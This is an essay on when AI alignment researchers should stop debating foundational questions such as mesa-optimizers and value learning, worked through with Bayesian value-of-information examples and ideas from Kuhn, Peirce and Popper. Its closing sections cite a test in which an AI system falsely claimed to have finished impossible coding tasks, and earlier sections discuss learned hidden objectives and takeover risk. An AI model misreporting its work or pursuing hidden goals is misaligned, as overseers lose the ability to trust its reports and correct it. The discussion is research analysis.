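# When alignment researchers should stop debating a foundational question and build on it

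## What it means to stop debating and start building

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. They still dispute some of the concepts they work with, and a few of these disputes concern foundational questions, whose answers many research projects in the field presuppose. A wrong answer to a foundational question can undermine all of those projects, but none of them would start if everybody waited for certainty. The field therefore needs a stopping rule, which is a rule for when to end an inquiry and act on what it has found so far. Two long-running disputes in alignment illustrate this problem.

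One such debate is over whether trained neural networks contain mesa-optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the word. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it is not an optimizer. A training procedure is one, because it searches through possible settings of a network for those that do well on a base objective, which the programmers chose. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer, and it searches using a mesa-objective that nobody wrote down. The two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge later. An agent that learned to solve mazes in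 which every door was red might be heading for doors or for red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. Work on "inner alignment", the effort to close the gap between the two objectives, presupposes that mesa-optimizers will occur. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers may not need this work if they can prevent mesa-optimizers from occurring.

The other dispute is over whether human values are learnable. Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches a record of behaviour for the objective that the behaviour serves best. Some objective always fits, since even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. It is harder to distinguish what a person actually wants from everything else that would explain the same actions. The dispute is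 therefore about identifiability, meaning whether even an unlimited amount of the available data could single out one answer. Any project to have an AI system learn its goals from people assumes that the data can at least narrow the answers down far enough.

### Five ways to stop

Researchers who agree to stop debating one of these questions may mean different things by it. They may have come to believe an answer, which is a matter of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. They may accept an answer, which means treating it as true in further work, whatever their credence. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's version of acceptance, "being willing to take p as a premise". Or they may pursue an answer, which means developing it because it is worth working on, without accepting it, as many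 nineteenth-century chemists did with atoms.

Researchers can also drop the question. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives an example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Benjamin Franklin's theory treated electricity as a single fluid, and in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed a version with two. Electricians stayed divided over it for many years, but they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the versions apart. Both camps continued their work using what the versions had in common, without having to change their minds.

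The remaining option is to replace the question with a narrower one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for explanations of how neural networks behave, did this with a belief at the root of its work, that every surprising regularity in mathematics has a reason behind it. Some researchers shared this intuition and others did not, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), so informal a statement seemed "difficult to argue about". ARC therefore wrote down a formal conjecture. Take a circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and that can also run backwards. Ask whether it has the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that kind, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing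 such an output. The probability that none of them does is then

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is already below one in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit with the property looks like an outrageous coincidence, so it ought to have some special structure. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking procedure which accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short hint about it, while for 99 percent of random circuits no hint would make the procedure accept.

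ARC also said that if the conjecture turned out false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and move to a new research direction. This is a reopening condition, an observation named in advance that would put a closed question back under debate. It would be hard to meet. With 100 percent in place of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, so fully refuting even the 99 percent version would prove that NP and coNP differ, a stronger result than P ≠ NP. A proof of the conjecture may not come either, since ARC suspects that, if true, it does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. The conjecture also may not match the original belief. ARC discarded two earlier versions, one of them partly because a checker could have succeeded just by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC now has a statement that other people can attack, but it still doesn't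 have an answer.

### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it (see Fischer 2025, *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*). In what he called the context of acceptance, scientists choose which of several rival theories to treat "as if it were true", for example when they decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. Laudan held that they should accept the theory that has solved more problems, and more important ones, than any competitor. In the context of pursuit, they choose what to work on, and he thought a research tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals is worth pursuing even if it has solved fewer so far. Laudan was answering a puzzle that Paul Feyerabend had raised. New theories are nearly always less well tested than established ones, so if scientists worked only with theories that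 met the standard for acceptance, no new theory could be developed far enough to meet it.

The distinction has held up better than the rule. Fischer objects that Laudan never explained how to measure a rate of progress or how to weigh one solved problem against another, so the rule is little help in choosing between two new ideas. Fischer prefers an approach that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, which is to estimate how much researchers could learn from a project, multiply that by the chance that it succeeds, and compare the result with the cost.

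ARC's main research programme is an example of pursuing an idea without accepting it, and its defence is closer to Peirce's reasoning than to Laudan's. ARC aims to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, use the explanations to predict how the network will act in new situations, and then train the network against those predictions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who is again the organization's head, rests the plan on two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent.

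It can make sense to build on a claim that is more likely false than true. Christiano sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most of those methods would tend to fail together, so a backup that works differently is worth a lot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present size, for instance from 20 percent to 19.6. If the bet is a bad one, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. These are one person's guesses, in an essay that also recruits staff, and the argument is only as good as the guesses. But it doesn't require anyone to accept the second bet. Insisting on better than even odds would also leave little to work on. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports from an interview that Christiano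 gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

ARC's researchers have also started work without settling their vocabulary. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that the team uses "mechanistic" without a clear definition. Instead, they follow a rule against assuming that the unseen behaviour of a network, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour they have seen. This rule has been enough for them to formulate concrete problems, such as estimating a network's average output from its weights without running it on samples. Winer says that progress on these problems brought more philosophical clarity, which led to further technical progress. If that is right, debating and building are less opposed than they sound, because the technical work produced some of the clarity.

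Many scientific disagreements that sound like disputes about which theory is true may be about which theory to pursue. Lichtenstein argues this from cases in astronomy, geology and genetics, where scientists who seemed to disagree about which theory was currently best disagreed more directly about which would be best later, or about which data and questions mattered most. Two alignment researchers could likewise agree on how likely it is that mesa-optimizers exist but disagree about whether to spend the next year working on them, and more evidence about networks would do little to resolve their disagreement.

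Alignment researchers might not need to agree on an answer at all. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer define the pursuit of a theory as rational relative to a set of goals and to whoever is pursuing it, either one scientist or a whole community. The best choice for one may not be the best for the other. The paper's example is a research body that could spend its whole budget on one theory that is as promising as any, or on two others, one just as promising and one slightly less so. Funding the pair may be the better choice. A community can have people work on incompatible answers without contradicting itself, though a single researcher could not consistently believe both.

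### Closing too early and too late

Closure is the point at which a research community treats a question as settled and stops working on it. It can come too early or too late. A community that closes a question too early builds on a false answer and discourages people from exploring the alternatives. If alignment researchers wrongly agreed that trained networks never contain mesa-optimizers, they might put all their effort into choosing better base objectives and leave the mesa-objectives unexamined. When closure comes too late, the community keeps putting time and people into a question whose answer would change nothing. The electricians would have made this mistake if they had kept designing experiments to count the electrical fluids.

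Settling a question too early does more harm when a whole field does it than when one team does. A team that builds on a false idea wastes mostly its own time, and other teams can carry on with the alternatives. When a whole field accepts the idea, few people remain who would notice the error.

Pursuit can also turn into acceptance without anyone deciding that it should. In 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, powerful AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He claimed only that such AI was conceivable and a natural priority for research. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a retrospective on that essay, Morgan S (2026) writes that most of the field came to think in these terms, "even if people forgot the original arguments". The premise has held up, at least according to Christiano, who considers the essay a good description of AI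 in 2026. If it had not, researchers who had forgotten the arguments would have been slow to see which ones had failed.

### Paradigms

Kuhn offers the best-known account of how sciences get past their foundational disputes. He describes a paradigm as a concrete scientific achievement that a community takes for a time as the foundation of its further practice. It has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of people away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Optics had no such achievement before Newton. Writers on light belonged to rival schools, each writer felt obliged to rebuild the field from its foundations, and their books were often as much about arguing with other schools as about studying nature. Franklin gave the study of electricity such an achievement when he explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.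 After that, Kuhn writes, the end of debate between schools "ended the constant reiteration of fundamentals", and electricians turned to more precise and specialized work.

Franklin's theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. By Kuhn's account this is normal, because no paradigm ever explains all the facts it faces, and researchers who waited for one that did would wait forever. But the electricians stopped arguing because the Leyden jar had given them more productive work, not because they had resolved to stop. Kuhn's account is therefore hard to use as a rule for when to stop debating in a field that has nothing comparable yet. Kuhn also acknowledged that research within a paradigm often suppresses novelties that threaten its commitments, though he thought stubborn anomalies would eventually bring them back.

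Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that has led to debate over whether alignment needs a paradigm. The research group Dovetail, in *Pre-paradigmatic*, explains the term as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* quotes a harsher dictionary definition, "a science at a primitive stage of development". Dovetail adds that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm, so it frames many of its own projects as searches for definitions. Kuhn's history only partly supports that strategy, since early electrical researchers united around a successful explanation of a particular device.

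### Why conceptual disputes are hard to end

An empirical dispute can end when someone runs a test whose result both sides agreed to accept, but in a conceptual dispute the meanings of the terms tend to shift as people argue. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, for example, a reader asked how existing methods could have a 70 to 80 percent chance of holding up when, according to the same essay, they had not aligned even today's systems. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant something narrower, that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. This cleared up most of the confusion, but the two then disagreed about what counted as "existing techniques". The reader thought that most of what developers do is ordinary training by reward, which hardly deserves to be called an alignment technique. Christiano counted adjustments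 to the training environments, said that he did not care much about the semantics, and judged that their remaining difference "doesn't seem worth arguing about here". The reader answered that the point had never been semantic, because it concerned what most of the field works on. They took several rounds to find a substantive disagreement, about how likely such adjustments are to work on far more capable systems, and then ended the discussion without pursuing it.

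The other obstacle is the lack of an agreed test. *Disagreements about alignment* argues that alignment does not follow the standard scientific method, and that its researchers therefore might not agree on which research agendas could succeed. What counts as a test can also depend on a definition, as it does with mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour, so no experiment on behaviour alone can settle whether a system is one. Somebody who thinks of goals as patterns in behaviour would regard such an experiment as decisive. Even a clear view of the internals might not resolve the underlying worry, because Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe goals that concern them.

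Experimental scientists also have trouble ending arguments, though less than alignment researchers do. Fischer describes a long debate between Harry Collins, who held that scientists decide partly by negotiation which experimental results to accept, and Allan Franklin, who defended the strategies physicists use to establish that a result is trustworthy. On either view, physicists have practices for ending an argument about a measurement, while alignment researchers have few for ending an argument about a concept.

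### What could show when to stop

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether to stop debating a question and build. Theories of rational inquiry can help work out what a stopping rule should take into account, once somebody has fixed the goal. Computer models of research communities can show whether a given pattern of communication is enough to cause early closure, but not how often real fields follow that pattern. Historical cases show actual closures and what was lost through them, though the people who select the cases already know how each one turned out. Surveys and recorded debates show what alignment researchers believe and where they disagree, but not who is right. The most direct evidence comes from the experiments and theorems on mesa-optimizers and value learning, where researchers went ahead without an agreed answer and we can check whether their work brought one any closer.

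## Bayesian stopping rules and the value of information

Bayesians treat whether to stop debating as a decision like any other. They describe an inquirer's beliefs as probabilities, called credences, and the inquirer's aims as utilities, numbers that measure how much the inquirer values each outcome. A rational inquirer picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the inquirer's credence in each. Running another experiment and starting to build are both options, so the inquirer can compare their expected utilities.

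### Why free information is worth having

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson asked why people prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. The chance that a face-down card is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But if the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Each figure is correct given the evidence behind it, yet anyone who had to bet would rather use 1/5. Hosiasson's answer was that bets made with more information have at least as high an expected gain as bets made with less. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), philosophers largely overlooked this argument and credited the result to I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967.

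Suppose an inquirer has to choose an act *a*, whose utility u(a, s) depends on the state *s* of the world, and has credence P(s) in each state. Choosing now is worth

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

The inquirer could instead run an experiment first, update on its result *e*, and then choose the act that looks best. The expected utility of that plan is

V(informed) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

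The value of information is V(informed) − V(now). Good's theorem is that it can never be negative if the experiment is free. To see why, note that P(e) P(s | e) equals P(s) P(e | s), and write g(a, e) for Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) u(a, s). Then

V(informed) = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e) = V(now).

On the left, the inquirer picks the best act for each result, whereas on the right they have to pick one act for all results. Since they could also pick the same act every time on the left, the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger only if there is some chance of a result that would make them regret the act they would otherwise have chosen. Information therefore has practical value only if it might change what somebody does.

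The theorem concerns expected value, so learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, find that it is windy, and get 6 instead of 8. Still, they were right beforehand to expect that learning would help.

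The proof also needs some assumptions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Running the experiment must not change the thing under study, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The inquirer must also be certain of updating correctly and then acting on the result. A research team that would continue with its agenda whatever the result gains nothing from even a good study. The theorem also fails for people who are averse to ambiguity, who by Pettigrew's account will sometimes pay to avoid information. That matters for foundational questions, where few people have precise credences.

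### Two research agendas

Suppose a team must choose between two research agendas, and the better choice depends on a disputed claim H, such as the claim that trained networks contain mesa-optimizers. Agenda A has a value of 100 if H is true and 20 if it is false. Agenda B has a value of 40 if H is true and 80 if it is false. With credence p in H, the expected value of A is 20 + 80p and that of B is 80 − 40p, so the team should choose A if p is above 0.5.

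If the team's credence in H is 0.6, A is worth 68 and B is worth 56, so without more information the team should start on A. If the team could find out whether H is true, it would choose A in one case and B in the other, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. Perfect information is therefore worth 92 − 68 = 24, which is the most any study of H can be worth.

A real study might give the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not H is true. The chance that it supports H is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, the team's credence in H rises to about 0.86 and the team chooses A, which is then worth 88.6. Otherwise the credence falls to about 0.27 and the team chooses B, which is then worth 69.1. The expected payoff is 0.56 × 88.6 + 0.44 × 69.1 = 80, so the study is worth 12. If each month of delay lowers the payoff by 4, the team should run the study only if it takes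 less than three months.

| Credence in H | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of perfect information | Worth of the 80% study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 28 | 76 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 68 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 76 | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 44 | 6 | 0 |

The study is worth nothing once the team's credence in H is above 0.8 or below 0.2. At 0.85, for example, a result against H would lower the credence only to about 0.59, and the team would still choose A. Neither result would change its choice, so it should skip the study even if the study is free. H is still unsettled, though, because the team sees a 15 percent chance that it is false.

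This may explain some disagreements about whether to continue a debate. If two researchers agree on all four payoffs but have credences of 0.6 and 0.9, one would give up almost three months for the study and the other would see no use for it.

The calculation covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. Networks might contain something between a real optimizer and a bundle of habits, and both agendas might be useless for dealing with it. Testing H would not reveal that, and the table includes no value for a debate that might. Pettigrew's credences also cover only a fixed list of possibilities that the inquirer already has in mind. A team can assign some credence to "none of the above", but it has no payoffs to enter for it. (Some critics, such as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, reject Bayesianism on broader grounds.) So a zero in the last column is a good reason to stop testing H,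 but not to ignore someone who thinks H is the wrong question.

### When to cease inquiring

Pettigrew's rule is to stop inquiring when some other available act has higher expected utility than continuing. That act could be a different inquiry or something unrelated to inquiry, such as making a sandwich. The same comparison applies to starting or reopening an inquiry. Pettigrew describes a detective who searches a day's worth of security footage because DNA tests seem too expensive. When the detective learns that the tests are cheap, it makes sense to drop the footage, even though starting on it was reasonable.

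A person who cares only about making one particular decision well has no practical reason to keep inquiring once no evidence they have the resources to gather would change that decision. They may still have an epistemic reason if they also want accurate credences for their own sake. Unless they become certain, there will almost always be further evidence that they expect to make their credences more accurate. At a credence of 0.85, the free study would still improve the team's picture of H, and a philosopher might reasonably want to run it. Pettigrew thinks that epistemic returns diminish too, so even someone who only wants knowledge will eventually learn more from a different question.

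Long debates about foundations may continue partly because people confuse epistemic reasons with practical ones. "We still don't know whether H is true" is an epistemic reason to continue, and it applies as long as anyone is uncertain, even if the answer wouldn't change anyone's work. A team that stops for practical reasons has not established that H is true and shouldn't tell others that it has.

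The rule also helps a team specify when to reopen a question. For the team with a credence of 0.85, a study that is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing, but one that is right 95 percent of the time would be worth 6. The team could write down in advance that it will return to the question when a study that accurate becomes available for less than 6.

Judging every step of an inquiry on its own would be a mistake. Pettigrew compares some inquiries to a course of dental work, in which one procedure may leave the patient worse off until the next. At a credence of 0.85, one study that is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing because it can't change the decision by itself. Two such studies with independent errors are worth about 3.7 together, because two results against H would lower the credence to 0.26 and lead the team to switch to B. A team that evaluates each study separately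 might therefore never run both.

Some studies can be expected to make decisions worse. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives the example of a person about to look at a wall, who is 99 percent confident that it is red and 1 percent confident that it is white under red light. It will look red either way. On some philosophical accounts of evidence, looking would give the person the evidence that the wall *is* red, and their credence would rise to 1 even if it is white. If they have to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure payment of 0.995, they should take the sure payment before looking, but afterwards they would take the bet. By their current credences, they should therefore decide without looking. Good's proof rules this out by assuming that the inquirer will learn which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true.

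A philosopher could reply that the person learns only that the wall *looks* red, which should leave their credence at 0.99. Das's more elaborate examples produce the same bias even when all the evidence is true, though they still depend on the view that perception can give us evidence about the world rather than only about how it appears. Researchers can show this bias without holding that view. Every record of behaviour fits some objective, so a team that treated a good fit as proof that it had found what people want would become more confident whatever people wanted. One precaution is to name, before the study starts, a result that would lower the team's credence. If nobody can think of one, the team should skip the study.

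Much of the debate about a foundational question involves no new observations, only thinking. The standard theorem does not cover this, because an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the evidence. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change through thought alone. Skyrms extends the theorem to such changes, provided the thinker's present credence equals their expected future credence. But the theorem still assumes that thinking uses no time or other resources. A team can weigh the time and effort of a month of argument against the expected benefit, as it would for an experiment, but it first has to estimate how far the argument is likely to change its credences, which also takes thought. At some point the team has to stop without having calculated that this is the best time to stop.

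### One result at a time

A team does not have to decide in advance how many studies to run. In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem of when to stop making observations if they are made one at a time and each has a cost. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved the Bayesian version two years later. When there are only two possibilities and every observation costs the same, the best policy is to set an upper and a lower boundary, keep observing until the evidence reaches one of them, and then act.

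Suppose the team with a credence of 0.6 can run a series of one-month studies with independent errors. Each study is right 80 percent of the time and reduces the payoff by 4 through delay. If the first result supports H, the team should stop and choose A. If it goes against H, the team's credence falls to about 0.27, and it should run another study because one more is worth 4.4, slightly more than the 4 lost to delay. The best plan is to choose A once the results for H are one ahead, and B once the results against H are two ahead. After subtracting the losses from delay, this plan is worth about 9.7, compared with 8 for running exactly one study.

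The time already spent doesn't affect this plan. If the team had run twenty studies without reaching either boundary, and ten had gone each way, its credence would be back at 0.6 and it should run another, because it knows how much is at stake. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, model an inquirer who knows neither which option is better nor by how much. In their model, evidence tends to accumulate faster when the options differ more, so a long run of balanced evidence suggests that the difference is small. The boundaries therefore move closer together over time, and the longer the inquirer has been gathering evidence, the weaker the evidence they should settle for.

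Years of argument are therefore a good reason to stop debating a question only if the lack of an answer suggests that the answer matters little. That was the case for the electricians who could not tell whether electricity was one fluid or two. Years of argument are a weaker reason to stop debating mesa-optimizers, because poor tests alone could keep the evidence balanced even if a great deal depends on the answer.

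### The economy of research

Peirce had a less exact version of these ideas long before anyone proved a theorem about them. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes his 1879 note on the subject as an economic model for selecting research projects. *On the Justification of Abduction*, part of Peirce's 1902 plans and drafts, gives two general rules. The more we know about a subject, the less useful further knowledge of it is likely to be, and the more it is likely to cost. At some point a new field will offer more for the same effort, and Peirce thought new money should mainly go to opening up such fields. He allowed for many exceptions, such as Lord Rayleigh's small correction to the density of nitrogen, which turned out to be extremely useful.

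The drafts also contain advice about which ideas to take up first. Other things being equal, Peirce would start with "the hypothesis which if false can easily be proved to be so", even if it isn't the most likely one, because refuting it takes little effort and lets researchers move on to the others. He also advised against working on questions "concerning which facts are scanty and not to be gathered". In AI this advice can go out of date quickly, because new systems make it possible to gather facts that nobody could have gathered a few years earlier.

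Peirce recognized that a field and a researcher face different deadlines. As a member of the scientific world, an investigator can wait five centuries to decide whether a hypothesis is acceptable, but to continue their own work, they must be ready the next morning to go on with it or reject it. Peirce recommended a double state of mind, eager enough to give the experiment a fair try but committed to nothing beyond trying it. In other words, the researcher adopts a temporary working assumption while the field leaves the question open.

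The payoffs in the example of the two agendas are invented, and for real agendas they would be guesses. If B's payoff when H is false were 60 instead of 80, the study would be worth 5.6 instead of 12 and would justify a wait of only 1.4 months. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that, if the cost of waiting can vary over time in any way, every stopping policy is optimal under some pattern of costs, so a team that picks its cost estimates after deciding when to stop can justify any decision.

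Guesses can still help if the team writes them down first and then varies them. In the example, A remains the better choice at a credence of 0.6 under either figure for B, and only the time limit on the study changes. Some forecasting studies have tried to measure the value of information for real disagreements about AI. Greater precision is also worth pursuing only up to a point. In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls the humorist John Phoenix's mock survey of the road from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores, which added a driver's guess about one part of the distance to an absurdly precise and expensive measurement of the other. A team makes much the same mistake if it spends a year moving its credence in H from 0.85 to 0.87 while its payoffs could be off by half.

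### Decisions that cannot be undone

So far we have assumed that the team must finish its study before choosing an agenda. If it can change course later, it should often start building at once and run the study alongside. Suppose the study takes three months, and waiting for it would lose 12 in value, exactly what the study is worth. If the team starts on A immediately, it incurs that loss only if the study leads it to switch to B, which has a probability of 0.44. The expected loss from delay falls to about 5.3, so the study's net value is about 6.7 instead of zero. If switching from A to B also caused a one-off loss of 5, the net value would still be about 4.5.

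When a choice is irreversible, the team has to learn before it chooses. Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, study a decision maker who can either take an irreversible action or pay for more information. They show that waiting is best in more cases when the source of information is more accurate or the decision maker is more patient. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when good evidence is coming and the decision maker loses little by waiting for it.

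Choosing a research agenda is mostly reversible, although people who have built careers and codebases around one may be reluctant to leave it. Releasing a powerful AI system because a theory implies it is safe may be irreversible. If release gains 10 when the theory is true and loses 1,000 when it is false, it beats doing nothing only if the developer is more than 99 percent confident in the theory. A researcher could sensibly start work on the same theory at 60 percent confidence, or at 10 percent if the payoff is large enough. A field may have no single point at which it should stop debating a question, because the decisions that depend on the answer require different levels of confidence.

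### Waiting for AI systems to settle the question

Researchers could also put a question aside in the hope that AI systems will soon answer it with little effort. In the example, perfect information is worth 24 and each month of delay loses 4, so doing nothing until the answer arrives makes sense only if it is less than six months away. If there is an even chance that it will arrive at all, the limit is three months.

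However, the team can build while it waits. If a free and certain answer were three months away, the team could start on A now and switch if H turned out to be false, a plan worth 19.2 more than choosing A for good. An 80 percent study finishing at the same time would add nothing to the value of that plan. The prospect of an easy answer later is therefore mainly a reason to stop spending people's time on the question, and seldom a reason to delay building. The detective who expects cheap DNA tests next week can leave the footage alone and work on the rest of the case.

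Researchers can most realistically hope to get an answer with little effort in mathematics, where people can check what an AI system produces. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give proving a mathematical result as an example of a task on which experts reliably agree about what is correct. They also note that AI systems have written compelling but false proofs. A false proof does little harm if somebody checks it before building on it, so a team that had set a mathematical question aside could check an AI system's answer and use it without trusting the system.

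Many foundational questions in alignment have no equivalent of the check a computer can run on a proof. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work just by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, they can rely on experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research they have neither and must rely on "just thinking about it", as in philosophy or futurism, where disagreements tend to last. His examples of conceptual alignment research include Hubinger and colleagues' paper on mesa-optimizers.

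Carlsmith considers it unclear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate, and he points out that some ideas that once looked purely theoretical have become testable as AI systems improved. He would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objected that he underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. If the reader is right, AI systems that do good science will also have to be good at some conceptual work, and people could judge part of that work by the resulting science.

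Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, because some tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. They include choosing between research directions among these tasks. Training an AI system on human approval would tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems can also misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples. In many sciences later work would expose such errors, but in alignment an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

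In the example, an AI system's answer to a conceptual question can be treated as one more study of H, but nobody knows its accuracy. At a credence of 0.6, acting on a study that is right a fraction q of the time gains an average of 60q − 36 compared with ignoring it. The gain is 21 if the AI system is right 95 percent of the time and zero if it is right 60 percent of the time. If the answer is no better than a coin flip, a team that trusts it loses 6. Asking the same system ten times would not help much, because the plan for a series of studies assumed they were independent, and answers from a system with the same training are likely to share the same errors.

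Turning a conceptual question into a formal one gives researchers more reason to wait. An AI system might later prove or refute the Alignment Research Center's conjecture about circuits, and a computer could check the result. But the result would not show whether the conjecture matches the informal belief it was meant to express.

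## Critical rationalism and continued scrutiny

A Bayesian team ends a study with a credence and uses it to decide what to do. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher who founded critical rationalism, denied that a study could ever make a theory more probable. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) equates being rational with being critical. People who propose a solution to a problem should try as hard as they can to overthrow it, and if they don't, others usually will. No theory, including an answer to a foundational question, is then ever safe from further argument. But Popper also saw that testing has to stop somewhere, and he explained where.

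### No theory is ever justified

Popper started from David Hume's problem that no number of particular observations can prove a general law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper also rejected the view, held by many philosophers, that observations can make a law more likely, as when a thousand white swans are taken as support for the law that all swans are white. He held that observations can only refute such a law, which a single black swan would do.

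A theory can still earn what Popper called corroboration by surviving a severe test. A test is severe if the theory predicts something very unlikely given what people knew before. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different amounts, and the measurements agreed with Einstein's. On Popper's view, corroboration is only a report of how a theory has done in tests so far, and is no evidence that the theory is true. In the example of the two agendas, a study that was right 80 percent of the time raised the team's credence in H from 0.6 to 0.86. Popper would say only that H had survived a test, and not a very severe one, because the study had a one in five chance of supporting H even if H was false.

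Popper did not want scientists to look for probable theories. The more content a theory has, the more ways it can be wrong, so the most probable theories are those with the least content. He preferred theories that rule out a lot, because they are easier to refute.

That preference bears on how researchers phrase a foundational question. No failed search could refute "some trained network contains a mesa-optimizer", just as none could refute "unicorns exist". A single counterexample could refute either "no trained network contains one" or "every network trained in this way on these tasks contains one", and the latter would give an engineer much more information than the first version. Popper thought that an untestable claim could at best suggest a problem to scientists, as reports of sea serpents might, and that they should otherwise suspend judgement on it. But an untestable claim can become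 testable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Popper's examples was Copernicus's theory, which made no predictions that could have refuted it until later astronomers found ways to test it.

### Where testing stops

Researchers need an observation to refute a theory, and they can be wrong about observations too. Somebody who doubts a report of a black swan can ask whether it was really a swan, then whether the test for being a swan is reliable, and so on. Popper called the statements where this questioning ends "basic statements". A basic statement says that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, for instance that there is a raven in a certain spot. Any basic statement could be tested further, so logic never requires investigators to stop at a particular one. They have to decide to stop and "say that we are satisfied, for the time being".

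Popper says investigators should stop testing at statements that are especially easy to test, because they are likely to agree about those. If they don't agree, they continue testing or start again. If that fails too, they may conclude that different observers could not check the statement. Popper admits that a basic statement accepted in this way is a kind of dogma, but he thinks it is harmless because anyone who doubts it can test it further. What people see may cause them to accept the statement, but the statement cannot be justified by what they see, "no more than by thumping the table".

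The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes two comparisons Popper made for this. In the first, a jury follows a procedure and agrees on what happened, so that the court can apply the law. The verdict may be false, and a court can later quash it. In the second, science is like a building on piles in a swamp. The builders never reach solid ground, and they stop driving the piles deeper when they are satisfied that these will carry the building for now.

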